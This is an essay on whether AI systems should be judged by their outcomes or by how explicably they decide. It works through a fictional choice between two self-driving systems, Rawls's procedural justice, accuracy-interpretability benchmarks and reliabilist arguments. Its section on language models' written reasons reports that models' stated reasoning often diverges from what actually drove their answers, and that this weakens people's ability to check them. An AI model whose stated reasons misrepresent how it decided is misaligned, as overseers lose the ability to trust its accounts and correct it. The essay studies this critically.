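# Safer but less explicable AI: judging systems by their outcomes or by how they decide

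## What are the two ways of judging an AI system's decisions?

People commonly judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes decisions acceptably in one of two ways. Outcome-based evaluation means judging the system by its good and bad results, such as deaths, injuries or wrong diagnoses. Procedure-based evaluation means judging it by how it reaches its decisions, and by whether anyone can examine and justify them. The two methods often lead to the same verdict, since careless decision-making tends to cause harm. They can conflict when nobody can explain the decisions of the system that does the least harm.

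Consider a city where human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. The city council can replace them with one of two self-driving systems. System E would cause 60 deaths a year, and its engineers could explain after a crash why the car acted as it did. System S would cause 40, but nobody could explain why one of its cars braked, swerved or failed to stop. These figures are fictional, and the example treats them as certain, though real forecasts never are. David Weinberger, a senior researcher who wrote on the subject for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has used a similar example, which appears in RTInsights' *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut*. In it, self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 to 5,000 a year, but requiring every car to be fully explicable raises the number to 12,000.

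On an outcome-based view, the council should choose S. A system's safety gain is the harm avoided by choosing it over another available option. For S, that is 60 lives a year compared with human drivers and 20 compared with system E. If the council insisted on explanations and chose E instead, 20 more people would die each year. Weinberger also gave a reason to expect real choices of this kind. According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he argued that simplifying deep-learning systems until people can follow them would undermine the reason for using them, which is their complexity and nuance.

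A procedure-based view gives more weight to the decision subject, the person whom a system's decision is about or puts at risk. Suppose a car running system S injures a pedestrian, who asks why it did not stop. The council can truthfully reply that the streets are safer than they used to be, but that does not answer the question, and some philosophers hold that people have a right to an explanation in such cases. A defender of procedure might therefore choose E and accept the 20 extra deaths, or accept S only under certain conditions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes the academic debate in similar terms. One group denies that anyone needs explanations from a sufficiently accurate system. The other holds that reasons of autonomy and self-advocacy (people's ability to speak up for their own interests) override better outcomes.

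### Opacity and explicability

A system is opaque if nobody can explain why it produced a particular output, even with full access to its code. The usual example is a deep neural network, which turns an image or a loan application into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy. If a company hides how a simple program works, a court order could reveal it. But when a neural network drives a car, engineers can look at every calculation and still be unable to say why the car swerved.

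Buijsman gives two causes. There are too many operations for a person to survey, and the operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that no single operation stands for anything a person would recognise, such as a cyclist or a wet road. A hand-written rule, by contrast, might make a car brake when an object is less than thirty metres ahead. Every part of that rule has a meaning, so a reader can see what would trigger it and argue about whether thirty metres is enough. In a neural network, the same behaviour may depend on a great many numbers, none of which represents braking distance.

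Opacity also makes it hard to predict how the system will behave in general. Tesla's self-driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. The cause is easy to guess afterwards, but developers generally find such faults only through extensive testing. Researchers have since had some success in isolating parts of a network that cause particular outputs, but changing those parts does not always have the effect they intend.

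*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, and found that most of their content matched the four standard principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. It added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") with accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"). An explicable system is therefore one whose decisions people can understand and someone can answer for.

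Floridi and colleagues argue that explicability matters largely because their other principles depend on it. Nobody can tell whether a system is doing good or harm without some understanding of its effects. People who hand a decision to a machine need to know how it would act in their place. Holding a developer accountable for a bad result requires some idea of why it happened.

A company can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. The maker of system S could promise to compensate every victim, and so answer for each crash by paying for it, but it could not give the victim a reason. Much of the disagreement about S is over how much is missing when victims can get only payment.

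In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects that the principle is aimed at the wrong thing. Whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision and the harm it may do, not on who or what made it. We don't expect people to be able to explain every decision they make, only those that call for an explanation. An accurate weather forecasting system that nobody understands may frustrate meteorologists, but it wrongs no one, whereas a refused loan can change the course of a person's life. This objection seems right, and it narrows the dispute to decisions that seriously affect someone. It does not settle whether a system that does less harm through such decisions may leave them unexplained.

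### What it means to assess a decision ethically

Suppose a car running system S swerves away from a lorry and hits a cyclist. An investigator who wants to assess the ethics of that decision could be looking for three kinds of knowledge.

One way is to judge the system by its goal and overall record: what its makers designed it to achieve, how often it crashes, and whether its crashes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. People can know all of this however opaque System S is. Buijsman points out that such information gives people grounds to protest against the use of a system as a whole. It is much less useful for challenging a single decision, because a system with a good record can still go wrong in one case.

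The investigator may instead want to know which factors caused this swerve. Perhaps the car failed to detect the cyclist, or detected the cyclist but misjudged the lorry's speed. If the system is opaque, the investigator can't find this out, and even extensive accident statistics won't provide the answer.

Finally, the investigator may want to know whether the factors justified the swerve. If the engineers somehow discovered that the car gave the passenger's safety twice the weight of the cyclist's, they would have a complete causal account, but they could not settle whether that weighting was ethical by doing more engineering. Robbins makes the same point about lending. An explanation lets a person accept, challenge or overrule a refusal only if that person already knows which grounds for refusing are acceptable. They could not learn from the explanation itself that skin colour is an unethical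 ground or that a star sign is an irrelevant one.

Robbins concludes from this that a demand for explicable AI would make AI redundant, because people who already had a list of the acceptable considerations could write it into ordinary software and would not need machine learning. But a critic of a decision does not need a complete list. A loan officer can recognise skin colour as a bad reason without being able to name all the good ones or say how much each should count. This partial knowledge is enough to catch some wrongful decisions, if the factors behind them are visible.

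The claim that an opaque system "cannot be ethically assessed" is therefore too broad. Anyone can assess system S's record, even though nobody can find out why it hit a particular cyclist and judge whether the reason was good enough. Defenders of outcome-based evaluation think the record is what matters, while their opponents think the people affected by a decision are also owed the reason for it and a chance to question that reason.

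### Fair procedures and right results

Political philosophers had terms for this disagreement long before it concerned machines. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure certain to reach that result. In Rawls's example, several people want to share a cake equally, and the person who cuts it must take the last piece, so that person cuts equal slices. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that reliably meets it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but even a properly conducted trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people actually place fair bets of their own free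 will, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, distinguishes pure procedural justice, in which the procedure makes the outcome just, from all other cases, in which the justice of the outcomes determines whether the procedure is just.

Driving looks like an imperfect case. It has an independent standard, that nobody gets hurt, but no way of driving guarantees that result. Buijsman argues that people who consider accuracy sufficient treat AI the same way, though they do not put it in these terms. For them, a procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and a single decision is justified if it comes from applying such a procedure consistently. Rawls observed that utilitarians, who want institutions to produce the greatest total satisfaction, must see every institution as a more or less imperfect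 means to a goal they can specify in advance.

But even a trial can be judged by more than its rate of correct verdicts. *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures* (Blog of the APA, 2024) contrasts the views of two legal philosophers. Ronald Dworkin valued trial procedures for reducing legal errors, while Denise Meyerson holds that they also have value of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice allows for both views. Fair trials are justified largely because they mostly punish the guilty and acquit the innocent, but one can also ask whether a procedure gives people an adequate chance to advance their claims, or forces them to reveal humiliating personal information.

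Someone who cares only about correct verdicts would have no objection to a machine that read the evidence and convicted more accurately than any jury, without ever hearing the accused. Meyerson would object, since she holds that defendants should have the opportunity to be heard even when hearing them isn't needed to reach the right result.

How far this carries over to AI depends on the use. Refusing a loan or setting a prison sentence resembles a trial, because it is a judgment about a particular person who might have had something to say. A car's decision about a pedestrian is different, because the pedestrian has no case to present. In the two-car example, the procedural complaint arises mostly after the crash, when the victim or the family wants to know what happened and whether it was excusable.

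### Why this is not consequentialism against deontology

The two ways of judging an AI system's decisions don't match well with the ethical theories of consequentialism and deontology, in either direction. Consequentialism holds that right and wrong depend only on consequences, while deontology holds that some acts are right or wrong partly for other reasons, such as duties and rights.

Deontologists can consider the number of deaths when they judge a system. Rawls, whose own theory is deontological, wrote that every ethical doctrine worth attention takes consequences into account, and that one that didn't would be "irrational, crazy". A deontologist who believes that a council has a duty to protect people on its roads has a strong reason to prefer system S, and may think that no duty to explain outweighs that reason.

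Consequentialists can value explanations for their effects, since engineers who know why a car crashed have a better chance of preventing the next crash. They may also count more things as bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism describes versions of the theory that count violations of rights as bad results, to be weighed against losses of happiness or even ranked above them. A consequentialist of this type could consider an unexplained injury worse than an explained one and count the difference against S.

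A test of what makes an act right may not be a good method for choosing acts. Philosophers call the test a criterion of rightness and the method a decision procedure, meaning a way for people to make moral choices rather than the software in the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Total return determines how good an investment is, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund rather than try to pick winners. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classical utilitarians, all denied that people should consciously work out the greatest good before every act.

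Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why nearly all consequentialists recommend following familiar rules rather than calculating the consequences of each act. People often do not know all their options, the possible results or the probabilities. The time and effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit of choosing the better option, as when someone walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy. People also miscalculate and are biased towards their own interests. And if everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they calculated that it was for the best, trust would collapse and people would spend much of their effort protecting themselves.

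These reasons apply to the council. Its estimates may be wrong, and the companies supplying them may want to sell cars. A consequentialist could therefore support a rule against installing systems whose failures nobody can explain, believing that councils that follow the rule will cause fewer deaths than councils that trust their own forecasts. That person would choose E for consequentialist reasons.

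That defence of E has a limit, because the two-car example stipulates that the figures are correct. If they already include every death that better explanations would have prevented, a consequentialist who cares only about deaths has to say that S is the right choice. Buijsman thinks that opaque systems often produce worse outcomes than their accuracy suggests, but concedes that where one does lead to better results, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate explicable process. The remaining disagreement is whether an explanation matters to people apart from anything it helps to prevent, and supporters of either family of theories can answer yes or no.

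### One decision, a system, and the choice to deploy it

Some apparent disagreements arise because people are judging different things. One person is judging the swerve that hit the cyclist, another is judging system S as a whole, and a third is judging the council's choice to put S on the roads. A good system can make a terrible decision, and a council that picks a system without evidence can choose badly even if the system turns out well.

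Calculating expected value shows the difference between judging a system and judging the choice to deploy it. As Hooker explains, expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the council is only 90 per cent sure that S would cause 40 deaths a year, and sees a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault would make it 300. The expected number of deaths from S is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 300, or 66, which is worse than the 60 expected from E. The council would have an outcome-based reason to install E, even if S would in fact have caused only 40.

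Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with punishment. A legislator may set up a system of punishment because of its good effects on society, while a judge within that system should consider only what the defendant deserves, and should not jail an innocent person because it would be useful. The notes also raise the question of whether a concern for good effects would lead a legislator to adopt such strict rules.

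This suggests a compromise in which the council chooses between E and S by counting deaths, and investigators judge each crash by the rules of the road. The compromise covers only part of what people want to know. Investigators can check whether a car running S went through a red light or broke the speed limit, because those facts are visible from outside. But they can't check whether it acted on acceptable grounds when the rules left it a choice, as they did when it had to swerve one way or the other. When a judge states the grounds for a sentence, a higher court can reject them, but S states no grounds that anyone could review after a crash.

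## Must a safer system be harder to explain?

The two-car example assumes that nobody can explain the safer system. If engineers could build a car as safe as S whose decisions people could follow, the council would have no dilemma. Many people assume they can't, because they believe a more accurate model must be less interpretable. The evidence for this belief is mixed and depends heavily on the task.

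The belief that a safer system must be harder to explain has a sound basis, because a simple model can miss patterns that a complicated one captures. Suppose a car's software estimates collision risk by adding up points for speed, rain, darkness and other factors. Anyone can read the points. But rain may matter little at low speed and a great deal at high speed, and a fixed number of points for rain can't express that. Designers could add an entry for every combination of factors, but ten factors form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the list soon becomes too long to take in. A neural network can learn such combinations from data without anyone listing them, which can make it more accurate but also makes it hard to follow.

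### The statistical cost of interpretability

Flexibility has a cost too, so the complicated model does not always win. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed the cost mathematically rather than by experiment. They did not try to define interpretability. They assumed only that someone can go through the set of all models a learning program might choose, H, and mark a smaller set, H_I, as interpretable. The program then picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest mistakes on its training examples. The error of that model on new cases has two parts:

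error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. It cannot fall when the set shrinks from H to H_I, because every model in H_I was already in H. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the program has limited examples and may pick a model that fits them by luck. It often falls when the set shrinks, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit by luck. Requiring an interpretable model therefore improves accuracy if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

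The amount of data often decides which effect is larger. In an invented example, a bank's best possible flexible model would be wrong about 8 per cent of borrowers, and its best possible interpretable model would be wrong about 10 per cent. With 1,000 past loans, estimation error might add 5 percentage points for the flexible set and 1 for the interpretable set, so the interpretable model would have the lower error rate, at 11 per cent against 13. With a million loans, estimation error almost disappears, and the flexible model would have the lower rate, at about 8 per cent against 10. But if some interpretable model is as good as the best flexible one, requiring interpretability does not reduce accuracy, however much data the bank has.

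Companies that make self-driving cars collect enormous amounts of data, so they would gain little from lower estimation error. The more important question for them is whether any model that people can follow drives as well as the best opaque one, and statistical theory can't answer it. Even if such a model exists, it may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a short logical rule with three alternative sets of conditions. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can reliably learn a rule in that readable form from examples, but an efficient method can learn an equivalent rule that is much longer and harder to read.

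### Evidence from tables of data

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against the supposed trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something recognisable, such as age or number of past arrests. When such data is well prepared, complex models often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones.

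Rudin adds that a readable model helps people to improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple.

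Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules made correct and mistaken predictions at rates similar to COMPAS's. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This is good evidence that courts do not need COMPAS, but weaker evidence that opaque systems are unnecessary. COMPAS is secret, and Rudin notes that people could probably follow it if the company published it.

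Comparisons between machine-learning models test the claim more directly. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three opaque models with four interpretable ones on two public policy tasks. One was to predict from 1,044 Portuguese student records which students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to go. On both tasks, the best opaque model was 89 per cent accurate and the best interpretable model was 88 per cent accurate.

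But the models differed on the houses in a way that overall accuracy did not show. Bell and colleagues assumed that assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so they also checked how often each model was right about the houses it ranked in its top quarter. The best opaque model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored 85 per cent, while the best interpretable one, a single decision tree, scored 78. On the student task, the two kinds of model tied at 77. Two systems can therefore be equally accurate on average and still differ on the cases that people act on, so a council comparing cars would need to compare deaths rather than overall accuracy.

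Larger studies also found that explainable models often lost little or no accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each factor and add up the results, with seven common alternatives. After 68,500 runs on twenty datasets, it concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which people could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy in almost 70 per cent of cases.

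How much a small loss of predictive power matters depends on what is at stake. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. That might be enough for a shop forecasting its sales. But if system S prevents 60 deaths a year and a simpler system would prevent only 90 per cent as many, six more people would die each year under the simpler system.

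The gap has also grown since most of these studies. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks that developers train in advance, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table with some answers filled in, such a model predicts the missing ones without further training. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one in a single contest. In June 2025 the neural network RealMLP ranked first. By the end of October 2026 it was 21st, according to the full ranking in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). That ranking includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading additive model.

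| Method | Interpretable? | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1,859 | 8% |
| XGBoost (tuned) | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM (tuned) | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model (tuned) | Yes | 949 | 35% |

Elo counts only wins, so a method can earn a high rating by winning often but narrowly. The last column shows the size of the losses. EBM was not far behind XGBoost, which fits the earlier studies, but both were well behind the new models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on one of the new models, gives that model almost the same rating, 1,866.

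Rudin's claim held up well against the opaque models of its time, but it is now weaker as a general claim about tabular data. It is not refuted, because benchmarks with fixed datasets leave out the advantage Rudin saw in New York, where people read a model and then corrected the data. Averages also hide cases where an interpretable model does just as well, and some interpretable models are much better than others. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose internal features people can read as rules. On six of seven datasets, its score was within about 0.02 of XGBoost's on a scale from 0 to 1, and on the seventh it was 0.06 lower. On one dataset, logistic regression, a standard interpretable method, scored 0.36, while *XNNTab* scored 0.96 and XGBoost scored 0.97.

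If one simple model fails, another may still work, so a single failure doesn't show that an opaque model is necessary. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. A developer therefore has to try several, and some of the simplest models take much longer to train.

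### Images, driving and language

A table may have a hundred columns that people chose and named, whereas a photograph has millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone. Petkovic (2022) explains in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"* that a deep network builds its own features from the pixels, and these are hard to observe or understand. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. For example, a network might classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of pictures it has seen before. A person could then see which beaks the network matched, but not necessarily why it counted them as similar.

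This difficulty also applies to driving, because a car has to recognise what is around it. A realistic version of system E might use a neural network to detect objects and written rules to decide when to brake. After a crash, engineers could say that the car kept going because it had detected no cyclist, but they might not be able to say why it had missed the cyclist. None of the studies above compares explicable and opaque driving systems by the deaths they cause, so the gap of 20 deaths between E and S remains an assumption.

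The performance gap between simple models and large language models is widest for open-ended language tasks. No model simple enough for a person to follow can summarise a legal dispute or discuss a patient's symptoms as well as a large language model can.

### Why an explanation added afterwards is not enough

Developers can keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its outputs. If such post-hoc explanations were reliable, the council could choose S and still tell victims why S had hit them. But such an explanation can fit the outputs and still be wrong about what caused them.

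Suppose an opaque model refuses a loan whenever the applicant's debts exceed half of their income, and nobody knows this. Of 100 applicants, 50 rent their homes and 50 own them. Forty-five of the renters and five of the owners have debts that high. A second program analyzes the decisions and produces the explanation that the model refuses renters. This matches 90 of the 100 decisions, and it sounds plausible because a bank might well prefer homeowners. But the model never used housing status. A renter who believed the explanation might complain about discrimination against renters, or buy a house with a large mortgage instead of paying off debt, which would have helped.

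Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model using race could match the scores even if COMPAS used only those two. Nobody outside the company could check whether COMPAS itself used race.

Rudin goes further and says that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of it, and people could use the copy instead. That seems too strong for a single decision. "Your debts exceed half of your income" would faithfully explain one refusal even if it left out everything else the model does. The more serious problem is that the applicant can't tell this explanation from the false one about renting, because both sound reasonable and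 checking them requires knowing how the model works.

Popular explanation methods have this weakness. SHAP divides a prediction into numerical contributions from each input factor, while LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with a method that removes factors one at a time, on 32 datasets. They warn that an explanation can look plausible without capturing the model's internal reasoning, and found that explanations did not always correlate with how well a model predicted. For images, a common method highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The highlights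 don't explain why the network chose either label.

### Can explaining improve prediction?

Li (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that the trade-off arises only because explanation and prediction are treated as separate aims. Post-hoc methods explain a prediction after the model has made it, so a better explanation cannot improve the prediction. Li instead built a system in which the prediction depends on the explanation. One copy of a language model, GPT-4o, reads labelled examples and writes rules in ordinary language. A second copy predicts new cases and is instructed to use only those rules. A third examines the errors and rewrites the instructions, and the cycle repeats until the errors stop falling.

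On a dataset of 165,034 bank customers, the system was 92.1 per cent accurate at predicting who would leave, compared with 90.2 per cent for the winning entry in a public competition and 83.5 per cent for TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model. It also beat the competition winner at predicting how long transplant patients would survive without a serious setback. The language model did worse when Li had it predict directly from the data without writing an explanation first.

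So writing explanations need not make predictions less accurate. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true patterns in the data, while a person affected by a decision needs to know what produced it. A rule might correctly state that older customers leave more often, even though the model relied on something else for a particular prediction. Li's predictor is itself an opaque language model, and it may not follow the rules it is instructed to follow. Li has shown that explanation and accuracy can improve together, but not that people can now get faithful explanations of how the most accurate systems decide.

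### The written reasons of language models

Language models seem to offer what S lacks, because they can write out their reasons before or alongside an answer. If those reasons led to the answer, people can judge the procedure by reading them.

Researchers have begun to grade such reasoning directly. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, such as noticing a relevant consideration or weighing a trade-off. A model can therefore lose points for poor reasoning even if it reaches a defensible verdict. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench.

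A high score on such a test shows that a model can write good moral reasoning, but not that the reasoning produced the verdict. Suppose a model recommends giving a kidney to the younger of two patients and writes that the younger patient would benefit for longer. A grader might approve. But if the model recommends the same person after someone swaps the two ages, and the other person after someone reverses the order of the names, then the order of the names decided the verdict. The written reason would be good but not faithful.

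Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 finding by Barez and colleagues that models' written reasoning frequently diverges from the hidden computations behind their answers. They add that researchers are still unsure whether anyone can ever fully assess how faithful that reasoning is. Training a model on written principles does not solve this problem, since a principle may appear in a model's output without having influenced its decision. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so people may also have less reasoning to check.

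Written reasons are still useful evidence. They can reveal a bad consideration that people would otherwise miss, and people can test them by changing the facts they mention, as in the kidney example. But people should do that testing before they treat the reasons as an account of how the model decided.

### When the choice is real

The council can avoid choosing between safety and explanation if an interpretable system is as good as the opaque one at preventing the harm that matters. That is a realistic hope for many decisions that use tables of data, such as predicting rearrest. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would force them to look for one. A fair search would include several modern methods and allow time to improve the data.

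The choice is real when a serious search of that kind still leaves a gap and nobody can obtain faithful explanations of the better system. This is most likely in tasks that depend on images or open-ended language, and it has become more likely for tabular data since tabular foundation models appeared. Even then, the more accurate system may not be safer. Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. Petkovic reports that a medical model may score well because it has learned to recognise which X-ray machine a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Recognising that machine would not protect patients at another hospital. Before giving up explanations to save 20 lives a year, the council needs good evidence that S would save them on its own streets.

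## Why prefer the safer system when nobody can explain its decisions?

Suppose the council has searched seriously for an interpretable system as safe as S and found none, and has good evidence that S would cause 20 fewer deaths a year than E. Philosophers have offered four main arguments for choosing the opaque system in a case like this. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

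### Avoidable harm

The simplest argument has two premises. Choosing a less accurate system over a more accurate one exposes people to avoidable harm, and nobody should do that without good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for it. So unless E's explanations are worth 20 lives a year, the council should choose S.

The philosopher Alex John London argued this way about medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes and criticises London's best-known remark, that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London applied this to cases where nobody has concrete assurance that the preference will bring patients other benefits. Someone can therefore still choose a simpler model in a particular case, but the burden of proof is on them.

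Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its workings were still uncertain. Doctors have also chosen treatments partly because of a convincing explanation that was wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

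The mastectomy case is good evidence that an explanation can't replace a test, but weaker evidence that a test makes explanation unnecessary. Aspirin is also an imperfect comparison. A doctor can say that she prescribed it because the patient is in pain and aspirin relieves pain, even if how it works in the body is unknown. When an opaque system recommends chemotherapy, nobody can say why it chose that treatment for this patient. London answers that doctors constantly adjust treatments for age, other illnesses and much else that trials did not cover, using judgement they can't fully put into words. But that answer compares machines with doctors rather than with drugs, so it depends on the double-standard argument below.

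London also limited the claim to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will hold, and London did not suggest that they should stop doing so. Driving falls between the two. The physics of braking is well understood, but nobody can list all the features that identify a shape in the rain as a cyclist. On London's reasoning, the council would have less excuse for accepting an opaque braking rule than an opaque method of detecting cyclists.

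The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton posed the argument as a question on Twitter in February 2020. A cancer patient has to choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but has a 90 per cent cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. It is hard to answer yes, because a ban would leave ten more of every 100 patients uncured.

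But people can oppose a ban and still want conditions, such as a duty to tell patients which surgeon they are getting. Hinton's patient accepts the risk personally and can refuse, whereas a pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing the road with S. The only alternative in Hinton's question is a human surgeon, and some patients might well prefer an explicable AI surgeon that cured 89 per cent.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

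Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors can have good reason to believe a diagnosis without seeing how a system reached it, which critics of opaque systems often deny. They rely on computational reliabilism, a theory about when people may believe a computer's results. It holds that people have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, and that they can establish reliability without following the process step by step. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors may believe that a dose is right even though nobody can trace the calculation.

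Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- Developers can check the system's answers against known solutions and experimental data.
- They can test whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some quirk in how they built it.
- They can consult the history of successes and failures in building and running such systems.
- Experts can judge the results against what they know of the field.

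They added in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that the list can be extended and that trust comes in degrees, depending on how good the evidence is. Durán later grouped the evidence into technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists public debate, expert debate and stress-testing as examples of social scrutiny.

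Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the first doesn't solve the problem of opacity, because people then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but not to interpretable models, which need no second program.

On this theory, a system needs more than a high score to be reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per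 cent, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs.

Durán argues that the score still gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they moved. Developers can also raise a score through their choice of data and settings. The network does well on technical performance but fails on expert knowledge, because no sound science connects the shape of a person's mouth with crime.

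That verdict is surely right, but it creates a problem for the theory, because aspirin also lacked a sound theoretical basis. A better way to distinguish the two is by how people tested them. Doctors could give aspirin to people in pain and see whether the pain eased, while Wu and Zhang showed only that their network could sort a fixed collection of photographs. Critics could also dismiss the network easily because faces were its only input. If a court used an opaque system that combined photographs with a hundred other facts, experts would want to know how much the photographs counted but would be unable to find out.

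A reliable system can also become unreliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that correctly treats an address near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may start overdiagnosing people who live there. Some of them have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and since they survive, nobody notices the mistake. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. They point out that aspirin, by contrast, works the same way from year to year.

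The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem. He argued that a single grave error can destroy people's reasons for trusting a system, even if it hardly changes the error rate. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because engineers had reused software with a good record on Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts the problem as a serious challenge but replies that such errors happen when some evidence of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people should suspend or revise their trust accordingly. This fits Ariane 5 well but is less help in advance, because the engineers presumably thought they had checked enough.

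Even where the argument succeeds, it justifies only a belief. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this with the example of a system that reliably detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the system can still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects.

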